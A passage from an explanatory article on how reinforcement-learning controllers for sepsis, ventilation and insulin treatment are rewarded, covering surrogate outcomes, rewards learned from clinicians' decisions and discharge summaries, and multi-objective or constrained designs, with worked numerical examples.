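where C is the cost of each treatment and λ its weight. If the final potential were zero, as the theorem requires, only the treatment costs would depend on the controller, and the best policy would be to treat nobody. medR works only because the final potential stays in the total, so the goal becomes good measurements at the end of the window at a low cost in treatment. For sepsis, the window closes 48 hours after diagnosis. Xu and colleagues derive this formula themselves and break with the theorem deliberately, because they want the cost of treatment to affect which policy is best.

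The numbers in the reward code matter a great deal. In the example sepsis function, the potential runs from 0 to 1, and each hour at the highest vasopressor dose subtracts 0.25 from the reward. Four hours at that dose would cancel out about as much reward as the controller could gain by taking a patient from the worst possible state to the best. Many patients in septic shock need the drug for longer.

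The function also halves the potential every 48 hours to discourage long stays. Together with a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, this leaves 56 per cent of the final potential if the record ends after 24 hours and 17 per cent if it ends after 72. No term distinguishes discharge from death, so the controller can earn more reward for a patient who dies after a day with middling measurements than for one who has fully recovered by day three. The survival score should exclude functions that do this often, and the training method keeps the controller close to treatments that doctors gave, but the flaw remains in the reward.

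Xu and colleagues tested medR on records of 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. They estimated each policy's value by weighted importance sampling, and higher values are better.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' own decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Short-term measures only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
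| Both | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR, using GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

These are off-policy estimates, and no patient received treatment on medR's advice. Xu and colleagues scored all the policies with a reward generated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. If that reward also gives higher scores for healthy-looking measurements, policies trained on such measurements have an advantage over one trained on survival. medR is clearly ahead of the hand-written rewards only on ventilation. On sepsis its 95 per cent interval overlaps that of the short-term reward, and on dialysis the intervals are more than 25 points wide and overlap almost completely.

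A separate comparison better supports rewarding changes. When Xu and colleagues removed the potential difference from their reward, the survival score fell from 0.68 to 0.44 for sepsis and from 0.69 to 0.41 for ventilation. But these are correlations among patients whom doctors treated. Patients with higher rewards tended to do better, which doesn't establish that raising the reward through treatment improves survival.

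### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice gave a condition for this in 1989. A surrogate S can replace an outcome Y in judging a treatment A if

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

This means that once the surrogate is known, also knowing the treatment does not help predict the outcome. Suppose the surrogate for kidney failure is HbA1c at six months, a blood test for average glucose. Among patients with the same HbA1c, those who took a new drug must develop kidney failure exactly as often as those who did not.

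Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) explain in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* that a short-term measure can serve as a surrogate for the outcome only if the treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through it. Glucose fails this test if the drug that lowers it also directly damages the kidneys.

The surrogate and the outcome must also share no hidden cause. Suppose frail patients tend to have both higher HbA1c and more kidney failure, and a drug affects the kidneys only by lowering HbA1c. Among patients with the same HbA1c, those on the drug needed it to reach that level, so they are frailer on average and more of them will develop kidney failure. Treatment therefore predicts kidney failure at a given HbA1c, even though its entire effect on the kidneys passes through HbA1c.

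Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) warn in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* that checking whether treatment still predicts the outcome after adjusting for the surrogate can mislead researchers when there is a hidden common cause, as in the HbA1c example. Bibaut and colleagues propose using many past randomised experiments. Randomisation balances frailty between the groups, so researchers can compare how far each treatment moved the surrogate with how far it moved the outcome. This method suits companies that run experiments constantly, but medicine has far fewer trials that record both a surrogate and a late outcome.

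### The surrogate index

A single measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang therefore proposed combining many measurements into one prediction, the *surrogate index*:

index = E[Y | S, X]

S now stands for all the short-term measurements and X for what is known about the patient beforehand, such as age. Researchers use older records, which include the long-term outcome, to fit a prediction of that outcome from the measurements. They then apply it to every patient in a new trial, which includes the treatment and the measurements but is too recent to include the outcome. Finally, they compare the average predicted outcome, or index, between treatment groups.

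In a hypothetical example of the calculation, older records give the ten-year risk of kidney failure for patients grouped by glucose and blood pressure at six months, and a new trial gives the share of patients in each group.

| Controlled at six months | Ten-year risk in older records | Share on new drug | Share on usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose and blood pressure | 4% | 50% | 30% |
| Glucose only | 8% | 20% | 20% |
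| Blood pressure only | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Neither | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The index for the new drug is 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.6 per cent. For usual care it is 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 10.8 per cent. After six months, the trial therefore suggests that the drug would prevent kidney failure in 3.2 per cent of patients over ten years.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The trial must assign treatment at random, at least among patients with the same known characteristics. Prentice's criterion must hold for the measurements taken together. A given set of measurements must also correspond to the same long-term risk in the trial as in the older records. If the drug in the example also damaged the kidneys directly and raised everyone's risk by 4 percentage points, the true risk on the drug would be 11.6 per cent, and the drug would do harm even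 though the index still showed a benefit.

A surrogate index could serve as a controller's reward at the end of each treatment period. The predicted risk of death that Parbhoo and colleagues used at each step is much the same, since it also forecasts the outcome from current measurements. The surrogate index adds a list of conditions under which maximising the forecast also maximises the outcome.

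### Learning a policy from the index

Yang and colleagues prove that, under the same three assumptions, the policy with the best average index also has the best average long-term outcome. They also show that choosing treatments requires less than estimating their effects, because a policy only has to pick the better treatment for each kind of patient. The index can therefore be wrong about the size of a benefit as long as it is right about the direction. If a drug prevents kidney failure in 1 per cent of patients and the estimate from the index is 3.2 per cent, the policy still chooses the drug. When the index is wrong about the direction, the loss is the true difference in outcome between the two treatments.

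Rewarding short-term measures that predict the outcome helps most when a treatment clearly works for some patients and fails for others. It helps less when benefits and harms nearly cancel, because a small error in the prediction can then reverse the controller's choice. Benefits and harms probably do nearly cancel for many sepsis patients when choosing a vasopressor dose, although each wrong choice would then do little harm.

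Yang and colleagues tested the method with *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to keep its digital subscribers. The treatment was a discount from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks, and the long-term outcome was revenue. In August 2018, 806 of about 45,000 sampled subscribers received the discount. They were selected at random, with a higher probability for those who seemed likely to cancel. The short-term measurements were each subscriber's payments and reading over the next six months, which the researchers linked to later revenue using earlier subscribers' records.

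After 18 months, the researchers could compare a policy learned from the index with one learned from actual revenue. The index policy earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95 per cent interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies agreed on 72 per cent of subscribers. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not do detectably better than offering no discounts. The index policies did detectably better than no discounts, except when the index used only one month of data. One month was too short because the discount had not yet ended, so nobody had reacted to the return of the full price.

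This is good evidence that an index can beat a simple short-term target, since both used early data from the same people and were judged on actual revenue. It is weaker evidence that an index can match the long-term outcome, because the interval still allows a loss of $24 per subscriber, and Yang and colleagues had projected a gain of only $40 over three years.

This business test was easier than a medical one would be for several reasons. The policy made one decision per person instead of hundreds. The researchers set the probability of each offer themselves, whereas medical records often omit the reasons for a doctor's choice. The surrogate was also part of the outcome, since the first six months of payments count towards 18-month revenue. HbA1c at six months is not part of kidney failure, so an index based on it has to predict the whole outcome.

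### Treatments that continue after the measurements

The discount ended after eight weeks, well before the six-month measurements. Many medical treatments continue for years after such measurements, and *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) shows that the index then leaves out part of the effect. The trial measurements reflect only the treatment given so far, and the index predicts later outcomes from earlier patients who had the same measurements but never received the new treatment. It therefore estimates the effect of a treatment that stops on the day of the measurements.

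The gap between the predicted and actual benefit can be very large. Suppose kidney function falls by 4 points a year under usual care and by 3 points a year on a new drug. After six months, treated patients are half a point ahead. In the earlier data, patients who were half a point ahead stayed half a point ahead because they all lost 4 points a year, so the index predicts a half-point benefit after ten years. Patients who keep taking the drug would be 10 points ahead by then.

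Tran and colleagues found this pattern in a computer simulation of sepsis. They varied the length of treatment from one step to the whole simulation, and measured the surrogates after one step. For ventilation combined with antibiotics, the true benefit grew with longer treatment, but the index estimate stayed equal to the benefit of a single step. The index was accurate for ventilation alone, but only because treating for longer made no difference.

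Treatments in the older records cause another error. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that invests more in customers who are already doing well. The later investments raise these customers' revenue, and the index wrongly attributes the increase to their early results. Suppose one unit of treatment raises a measurement by 1, half of that rise lasts into the next period, and the outcome is the sum of the measurement over both periods. The true effect is 1.5. If each extra point in the older records also led to 0.4 more units of treatment in the next period, the index would give 1.9.

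Doctors often do the reverse and treat more intensively when a measurement is bad. A patient with high HbA1c gets extra drugs, which prevent some of the harm it would have caused. High HbA1c then looks less dangerous in the older records than it is, and by the same formula, the index will understate the value of lowering it. Battocchi and colleagues correct for later treatments by estimating their effects and subtracting them from the outcome before fitting the index. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both those treatments and the outcome.

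For treatments that continue, Tran and colleagues replace the index with a value function. They use a short trial to estimate how treatment changes a patient's state and results from one period to the next, then calculate what would happen if those changes continued. In the sepsis simulation, the estimates were close to the true effects for long treatments and less accurate for short ones. The method assumes that the drug's effect in a given state stays the same over time. It also needs a full description of that state, and in a simpler simulation, the estimates were severely biased when an important variable was hidden.

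The trial must also include patients in every state that matters. For kidney failure, a one-year trial would have to enrol people at all stages of decline, including some close to failure. Researchers would then have to assume that a patient who reaches a late stage after nine years on the drug responds to it like a late-stage patient who has just started it.

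## The case for learning the goal from clinicians and patients

If one sepsis patient goes home in good health and another leaves hospital dependent on dialysis, the AI Clinician's reward is +100 for both, because both survived. Experienced doctors would not rate the two results equally. They consider how fully a patient has recovered, how much treatment it took and how the patient is likely to do over the next few years, but few could write this down as a formula. Some researchers therefore want a program to infer the reward, either from the treatments clinicians choose or from their judgements of how patients fared.

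### Inferring the reward from treatment decisions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with recorded treatment and looks for a reward under which that treatment is close to the best available, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best policy. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied it to deciding when to take intensive care patients off a ventilator and how much sedative to give them. They tried to infer the goal of treatment from treatment records that they presumed to be optimal, because medical records rarely state that goal.

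Suppose that only two things matter in deciding when to remove a breathing tube: the hours spent on the ventilator and the risk of having to put the tube back. The reward subtracts 1 for each hour and an unknown amount c for each reinsertion.

| Policy | Average hours on ventilator | Patients who need the tube again |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier removal | 80 | 15% |
| Doctors' actual practice | 100 | 5% |
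| Later removal | 130 | 3% |

If a reinsertion is as bad as c hours on the ventilator, the total penalty is 100 + 0.05c for actual practice, 80 + 0.15c for earlier removal and 130 + 0.03c for later removal. Actual practice is better than earlier removal only if c is above 200, and better than later removal only if c is below 1,500. The doctors' behaviour therefore implies that c is between 200 and 1,500. That range is wide, and a controller trained with c = 200 would tend to remove tubes earlier than one trained with c = 1,500. A reward of zero for everything also fits the records, since it makes every policy equally good. Methods that infer rewards from behaviour therefore need an extra rule to choose among the rewards that fit, such as picking the one that gives the doctors' policy the largest advantage over the alternatives.

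The calculation also assumes that doctors pursue their goals well. If they remove tubes late because the night shift is short of staff, the program will overestimate how much they fear reinsertions. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* argues that the assumption often fails because expertise, hospital protocols and patients all vary. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, which describes a controller for patients waking from general anaesthesia, suggests that it may also fail because clinicians may be unable to interpret in real time everything their monitors show. Even if the assumption held exactly, the doctors' policy would already be the best one under the inferred reward, so the controller could at best match them.

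Late outcomes also make the goal harder to learn, because it is hard to tell from choices alone whether a result is the goal or a means to it. A doctor who lowers HbA1c to prevent kidney failure prescribes the same drugs as one who cares only about HbA1c. Inverse reinforcement learning could easily identify low HbA1c as the goal, and the controller would then pursue a surrogate.

A more cautious approach uses past practice to rule rewards out. In *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez keep a reward only if it leads to policies that perform similarly to past practice and can be evaluated with confidence from existing records. They used the method to combine several clinical objectives into one reward for taking patients off ventilators. This guards against reckless policies, but it would also exclude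 a good policy if current practice were far from the best.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference learning uses people's judgements of results instead of copying their decisions. A doctor can say that one patient's course was better than another's without believing that either received the best treatment. Many people also find it easier to compare two cases than to score each one.

The *Bradley–Terry formula* turns such comparisons into a reward:

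P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

R(A) is the sum of the rewards at every step of patient A's record. For example, two sepsis patients might have records of three steps each. Patient A comes off vasopressors within a day and goes home, while patient B survives but needs dialysis. An untrained reward model might assign 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 to A's steps, a total of 1.3, and 0.1 to each of B's, a total of 0.3. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 per cent, that a clinician prefers A. If the clinician does prefer A, training adjusts the model to widen the gap. A gap of 2 would raise the probability to 88 per cent.

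One pair is not enough to determine which of A's steps deserves the higher reward. Over thousands of pairs, the model can learn which measurements and doses tend to occur in the preferred courses. It can then assign a reward to every step, even though the clinicians judged only whole stays. Like return decomposition, this makes the reward more frequent but doesn't establish which treatments caused the better results.

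### Rewards from discharge summaries

Collecting thousands of comparisons from doctors is expensive. The sepsis study introduced above, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives*, avoids the expense by using discharge summaries, in which doctors have already described how each stay went. Its data came from 25,370 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the patient's course:

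1. death after a rapid decline that doctors might have been able to change
2. death after a long or largely irreversible illness
3. survival with a poor outcome, such as new and lasting dialysis
4. survival with partial recovery
5. survival with good recovery

The model also rated each summary's relevance from 0 to 1, based on how informative it was about the treatment of sepsis. The researchers then paired patients with different scores, treated the higher-scoring course as preferred, and fitted a reward with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. Pairs count for more when the scores are further apart and both summaries are informative. If patient A scores 5 with a relevance of 0.9 and patient B scores 3 with a relevance of 0.8, the pair's weight is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. The fitted reward depends on 48 patient variables and the doses of fluid and vasopressor, so the finished controller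 does not need the summaries. The language model only grades the results here, whereas in medR it writes the reward function.

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries on the same scale. The language model's score matched a clinician's exactly 72 per cent of the time and was within one point about 99 per cent of the time. Two clinicians matched each other exactly 74 per cent of the time. Agreement on relevance was lower, at 49 per cent between the model and a clinician and 52 per cent between two clinicians. The model therefore scores summaries much as clinicians do when both follow the same instructions. However, the researchers wrote those instructions and did not ask the clinicians to compare patients by their own standards.

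The researchers used the same algorithm to train policies on this reward and on several others. They then measured how far doctors' actual doses were from the doses each policy recommended, and related that distance to patient outcomes. The analysis adjusted for age, severity, other illnesses and several other baseline measurements. The table gives the change in each outcome for each standard deviation increase in distance.

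| Outcome | Reward from summaries | Survival-only reward | Random doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive without organ support, out of 7 | −0.84 | −0.62 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.8 | +5.1 | −4.2 |
| Odds of death in hospital | +62% | +65% | no clear change |
| Fluid per 4 hours, in millilitres | +61 | +18 | +15 |

Organ support here means vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. Shock counts as resolved once the patient has gone 12 hours without vasopressors or low blood pressure. The policy trained on summaries did about as well on deaths as the one trained on survival, and it was more strongly associated with recovery and the amount of treatment. The researchers conclude that summaries capture aspects of recovery that survival leaves out, but they note that these associations do not establish cause.

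The recovery results are less persuasive than they look. For less severely ill patients, the learned reward consistently scored higher doses lower, and the policy favoured minimal treatment, so the doctors who agreed with it were often treating patients who needed little treatment. Such patients receive less fluid and spend more days without vasopressors almost by definition, whether or not the policy's advice is good.

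The random policy's result is evidence of this problem. Shock resolved 4.2 hours sooner for each standard deviation increase in the gap between doctors' doses and random ones. Random advice contains no medical knowledge, so this association must reflect which patients received which doses. A likely explanation is that patients on no drugs recover from shock earlier than patients on middling doses, and are further from a random dose on average. The study calls the random policy's associations weak or inconsistent, but this one is more than half the size of the main result and remained after the adjustments.

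A second test used 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. The researchers fitted a reward to the Boston data using only variables that both hospitals recorded, then used it unchanged to train new policies in Amsterdam. The advantage over the survival-only reward was smaller. Each standard deviation of disagreement with the new policies was associated with 0.59 fewer days without organ support, compared with 0.52 for the survival-only policy, and the 95 per cent intervals overlap heavily.

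### Preferences in ventilator controllers

VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings, combines offline reinforcement learning with the preferences of intensive care doctors. Lee and colleagues from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic and two other institutions published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), the team developed it on the records of 3,002 adults and tested it on those of 283 more in Seoul and 1,011 at Mayo Clinic.

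Patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice spent 5.0 more days free of the ventilator in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo Clinic. The comparison weighted patients to make the groups more alike. A second analysis, fitted Q-evaluation, used the records to estimate that VentPilot would achieve a higher return than the clinicians. That return is measured in units of the study's own reward, not in ventilator-free days.

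Good outcomes and agreement with VentPilot tended to occur together at two hospitals on different continents, so a quirk in one hospital's records is a less likely explanation. This comparison, like those for the AI Clinician and Duramax, can't show that following the advice would help patients. Nonalgorithmic notes that agreement may simply be more common when a patient is easier to manage. VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of a retrospective comparison and call for further clinical evaluation.

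This kind of result is also weak evidence that a policy's reward is the right one, because it appears for policies with very different goals. Outcomes were also worse when clinicians departed further from the anaesthesia controller's advice. In the sepsis study, the same was true of policies trained on survival, on vital signs and on discharge summaries.

Some systems learn preferences only to tailor their advice to the clinician. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (2026) describes a ventilator adviser that adapts to each clinician's style of adjusting the machine, within fixed safety limits. It uses a contextual bandit, a method that learns which option works best in each situation without planning further steps. In replays of old records and reviews by experts, its advice was more acceptable and needed fewer rounds of discussion.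 Doctors may well be more likely to use such a program. But if it would give two doctors different advice about the same patient, the difference comes from the doctors' habits, and at most one piece of advice can be best for that patient.

### The forecast in a discharge summary

The sepsis study used only discharge summaries available within 14 days of leaving intensive care, which cannot describe the years that follow. Yet the difference between a score of 3 and a score of 4 depends partly on a forecast of how the patient will live. Under the study's instructions to the language model, a 4 requires a guarded prognosis that is not near-terminal, and the model should normally take discharge to the patient's home as a sign of good functional recovery.

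Using a forecast is reasonable, and a doctor's may be better than one computed from blood tests. A doctor has seen whether the patient can stand and knows whether anyone is at home to help. But a forecast used as a reward is a surrogate, so Prentice's criterion applies to it too. If a sedative causes memory problems that appear only months later, the summary will not include them, and the controller will learn to use the drug freely.

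Doctors' beliefs about treatment can also affect the score. A doctor who thinks large volumes of fluid harm the kidneys may write a gloomier summary after giving them. Knowing how the stay ended may also lead the writer to describe a death as inevitable, which moves the score from 1 to 2.

The study does not test the forecast, because all its outcomes are known by discharge. It cites earlier research linking organ dysfunction during septic shock to deaths over the next ten years, but that link does not show that treatments that improve the score also prevent later deaths. A direct test would follow patients for years and check whether those with the same score fared equally well after different treatments.

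For an insulin pump, clinicians' judgements would provide even less information about the distant future. A specialist can compare two patients' glucose traces from the past month and say which looks safer, but will base that judgement on the glucose itself. A reward learned from such judgements would be a more refined version of time in range.

### Asking patients

The five-point scale contains value judgements that patients might reject. It rates a slow death above a rapid one that doctors might have prevented. That makes sense as an assessment of treatment, but some people would much rather avoid weeks of unsuccessful organ support. A move to hospice care counts strongly towards a score of 3, as does new dependence on a ventilator. For a patient who had asked to stop treatment, hospice may have been the best result available.

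Patients' own preferences can determine how to weigh one outcome against another. Suppose tighter glucose control would lower the 20-year risk of kidney failure from 12 to 8 per cent, but cause one extra episode of dangerously low glucose a year. One patient says the extra episodes would be worthwhile if the risk fell by at least 2 percentage points, and another says it would have to fall by 6. If kidney failure counts as −100, the 20 extra episodes count as −2 for the first patient and −6 for the second, or −0.1 and −0.3 per episode. The lower risk of kidney failure counts as +4 for both, so the net result of tighter control is +2 for the first patient and −2 for the second. The controller should therefore treat them differently, even though their medical prospects are identical. This difference in preferences would not show up in a population average, such as the values behind QALYs, or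 in a record of what doctors prescribed.

In 2012 Daniel Lizotte, Michael Bowling and Susan Murphy showed how to calculate the best sequence of treatments for every possible weighting of several outcomes at once. They applied the method to schizophrenia, where patients may have to weigh symptom relief against weight gain and quality of life. A patient's answers can then set the weights and so determine the policy, without retraining. The sepsis and ventilator systems described above learn from clinicians instead, partly because many intensive-care patients are too ill to answer and relatives must speak for them. Asking works better in long-term conditions such as diabetes, because patients can answer at a routine visit and change their answers after living with the treatment.

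But patients can supply only the weights. Both patients in the example needed to know that tighter control lowers the risk of kidney failure by 4 points, and that number has to come from evidence about the treatment's effects. If the true reduction were 1 point, tighter control would be the wrong choice for both.

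## The case for separate short-term and long-term goals

Designers who care about both short-term and long-term outcomes usually add them together in a single reward. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) describes a controller for children on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs and often the heart. The controller's reward combines short-term stability with later neurological injury. Some researchers think this is a mistake. They would reward the controller only for what it can influence, and handle long-term outcomes through targets, limits or an explicit choice by people.

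One reason is that a small change in the weights can reverse the recommended treatment. Take a patient on a ventilator, with invented scores out of 100. Deep sedation scores 90 for comfort this week and 40 for independence a year later, while light sedation scores 60 and 55. If independence has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the totals are

deep sedation: 90(1 − w) + 40w = 90 − 50w

light sedation: 60(1 − w) + 55w = 60 − 5w

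Deep sedation scores 60 to light sedation's 57 at w = 0.6, but 55 to 56.5 at w = 0.7. Few clinicians could say whether independence should get 60 or 70 per cent of the weight. The result also depends on the units. If the designers scored comfort out of 50 instead, light sedation would score higher even at w = 0.6, although nothing about the patient or the drugs had changed.

### Which deaths a controller should answer for

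Xu and colleagues, who designed medR, give another reason to keep late outcomes out of the reward. They argue that a controller "can only be held accountable for outcomes within its scope of control". If it loses reward when a patient dies 60 days after discharge from intensive care, it may wrongly learn to avoid stabilising and discharging patients. When Xu and colleagues trained controllers on survival for comparison, they therefore counted deaths before discharge instead of deaths within 90 days.

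That mistake is unlikely in their tasks because their controllers choose fluids, vasopressors, ventilator settings and dialysis doses, not when a patient leaves. A controller could still learn to avoid stable states, but only if stable patients appeared to die more often by day 90 than unstable ones.

In exact theory, a death that no treatment can change does not affect the best policy at all. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a reward that is the sum of two parts, one of which depends only on things the program's actions cannot influence. The value of a treatment then splits in the same way:

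Q(s, a) = Q_controllable(s, a) + V_uncontrollable(s)

The last term does not depend on the treatment a, so it adds the same amount to every option and leaves their order unchanged.

Only patients who leave intensive care alive can die after discharge, so a dose that saves more patients in intensive care can be followed by slightly more deaths later. Suppose 90 per cent of patients leave intensive care alive on one dose and 85 per cent on another, and a fifth of those survivors die by day 90 with either dose. Survival at day 90 is then 72 and 68 per cent, so the better dose still leads, but by 4 percentage points instead of 5.

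The real cost is in the amount of data. Dietterich and colleagues show that the average of N returns is within ε of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ Var(G) / (δε²)

The number of patients this bound requires therefore rises in proportion to the variance of the return G. Events outside the program's control increase that variance unless they tend to offset the controllable part. In the example, a randomised trial would need about 680 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at discharge, and about 2,060 at day 90. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) proves that programs can learn from less data by using the fact that their actions cannot influence some parts of the state.

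Counting late deaths can also make confounding worse when a program learns from hospital records. *Long-term outcomes and healthcare utilization following critical illness* followed 420,187 people who left hospital alive after intensive care. After one year, 17.5 per cent of those aged 75 to 84 had died, compared with 6.8 per cent of those under 75. A program can adjust for age, which is in the records, but often can't adjust for frailty.

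Xu and colleagues therefore have a good reason to leave out deaths that treatment cannot affect, but they do not show that treatment cannot affect deaths after discharge. A trial in severe sepsis suggests that it can affect some of them. Perner, Haase and colleagues (2012), in *Hydroxyethyl Starch 130/0.4 versus Ringer's Acetate in Severe Sepsis*, randomised about 800 patients to a starch solution or a salt solution. By day 90, 51 per cent of the starch group had died, compared with 43 per cent of the salt group. *Debate on HES safety is important, but must be based on facts* (Haase, Müller and Perner, 2013) reports that patients received most of the trial fluid in the first 38 hours. Choices in the first two days therefore changed how many patients were alive three months later. The trial compared types of fluid, whereas the AI Clinician chooses amounts, so the trial does not show that the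 amount matters as much.

Stopping the count at discharge also means that a patient who leaves alive and dies a week later counts as a success. *Comparing hospital mortality*, a study of heart attacks, strokes and hip fractures, warns that deaths in hospital alone can be a misleading measure of performance and recommends counting all deaths within 30 days, wherever they happen. *What outcomes should be evaluated in critically ill patients?* puts mortality among sepsis survivors at about 40 per cent in the first months after intensive care.

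### Targets from a slower loop

One way to separate the horizons is to give each its own decision-maker. With an insulin pump, the two loops would work like this:

1. At a clinic visit, the doctor and patient choose a glucose target g.
2. Every 5 minutes, the pump sets a dose that should keep glucose close to g.
3. Three months later, the clinic reviews the glucose record, HbA1c, kidney tests and the patient's experience, and then keeps or changes g.

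In formulas, the fast and slow loops have separate goals:

pump: maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(glucoseₜ, g)], where r = −|glucoseₜ − g|

clinic: choose g to maximise E[Σ Γᵏ Hₖ]

Here Hₖ is the patient's health in quarter k and Γ is the discount factor per quarter. The pump needs to plan only a few hours ahead, while the clinic plans decades ahead but makes just four decisions a year. If a patient with a target of 110 milligrams per decilitre has several dangerous lows, the clinic can raise the target to 125. A pump trained on a range of targets can follow the new one without retraining.

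Singh and colleagues take the targets for their chronic disease controller from clinical guidelines, such as blood pressure below 130/80 and HbA1c below 7 per cent, with adjustments for frailty, the risk of low glucose and life expectancy. They match the reward to ACCESS, an American government scheme that pays providers for reaching such targets. Their system also has a slow loop, but it learns about clinicians instead of targets. It uses clinicians' overrides of the program to estimate how capable they are and how likely the clinic is to carry out a recommendation. Neither loop checks whether 7 per cent is the right level of HbA1c, and the simulations measure how quickly patients reach control, not whether they avoid complications.

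Whether a glucose target is safe also depends on the controller that follows it. An average of 110 may be safe with a pump that keeps glucose steady and dangerous with one that lets it swing, so evidence about targets from older pumps may not apply to new ones. A glucose target is also a poor measure of success if reaching it does not improve health.

### Limits instead of weights

A designer can also maximise one goal and put a limit on the other. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, known as a constrained Markov decision process:

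maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ

R is the total reward, C is the total of a separate cost, and κ is the highest average C that people will accept.

For example, a clinic might want the most time in range with no more than one severe low a year. Suppose three pump policies are available:

| Policy | Time in range | Severe lows a year | Score if each low costs 2 points | Score if each low costs 4 points |
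|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 0.5 | 69 | 68 |
| Middle | 75% | 1 | 73 | 71 |
| Aggressive | 80% | 2.5 | 75 | 70 |

The limit selects the middle policy. A penalty would do the same only if it subtracted between 3.3 and 10 points for each low, and a clinician is more likely to have an opinion about whether one low a year is acceptable than about whether a low should subtract 3.3 points. The two methods can also lead to different choices when patients change. If a patient had twice as many lows on every policy, a penalty of 4 points would still select the middle policy, with two lows a year, while the limit would require the cautious one.

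Many programs find the right penalty automatically. They maximise R − λC and adjust λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(C − κ))

The step size β controls how fast λ changes. At λ = 2, the aggressive policy scores best but breaches the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 3.3, the middle policy scores best instead, and λ stops rising.

Xu and colleagues describe medR's penalty on treatment as part of a constrained problem. But their reward contains a fixed λ and no κ, so in practice it is another weighted sum and does not enforce any limit.

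The limit applies to an average, so half the patients could have two severe lows a year if the other half had none. Protecting each patient requires a fixed rule, such as stopping a pump's insulin when low glucose is forecast. A limit can also apply to a late outcome, for instance by capping the ten-year risk of kidney failure at 10 per cent. The program would then have to estimate that risk for every policy it considers, which is as hard to do from records as estimating a long-term reward.

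### Showing clinicians the trade-off

A third design keeps the rewards separate in a list, or *vector*, and lets people choose between them. The program discards a policy if another does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The remaining policies are *non-dominated*, and together they form the *Pareto frontier*. Two more options in the sedation example show how this works.

| Plan | Comfort this week | Independence after a year |
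|---|---|---|
| Deep sedation | 90 | 40 |
| Medium sedation | 72 | 46 |
| Light sedation | 60 | 55 |
| Light sedation with frequent drug changes | 55 | 50 |

The last plan is worse than ordinary light sedation on both goals, so the program removes it. A clinician would see the other three. Medium sedation is a reasonable compromise, but a program that first combined the goals into a weighted sum would never offer it, whatever the weights. Even at w = 2/3, where deep and light sedation tie at 56.7, medium sedation scores only 54.7.

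Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, used intensive-care records to compare two kinds of program, with one reward for survival and another for a short stay. The first kind was trained with equal weights on the two rewards. The second takes the weights as an input, so a clinician can change them from, say, 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5 without retraining the program.

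The favoured flexible program treats a patient's record as a sequence and predicts the next treatment, but the evidence for its advantage is weak where survival matters most. Importance sampling put its value at about 0.91 both when only length of stay counted and when only survival counted, but the confidence interval was 0.015 wide in the first case and 0.621 wide in the second. Fitted Q-evaluation ranked the programs differently, valuing the flexible program at 0.529 and one of the fixed programs at 0.574 when only survival counted. The two rewards also don't represent short-term and long-term outcomes for the same patient, since length of stay mainly measures the use of hospital resources.

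As with patients' own preferences, a frontier helps only if the estimated effects of treatment are right.

### Values at several discount factors

In the fourth design, the program uses one kind of reward but estimates Q separately for several discount factors γ. With decisions every three months, γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 give effective horizons of six months, two and a half years and 25 years. A drug with early side effects might look worse than no treatment over six months but better over 25 years, and a clinician could see this conflict instead of receiving a single recommendation. The estimates should all assume the same later treatment, so that they differ only in horizon.

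Adding these values back together can produce bad decisions. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The total values are:

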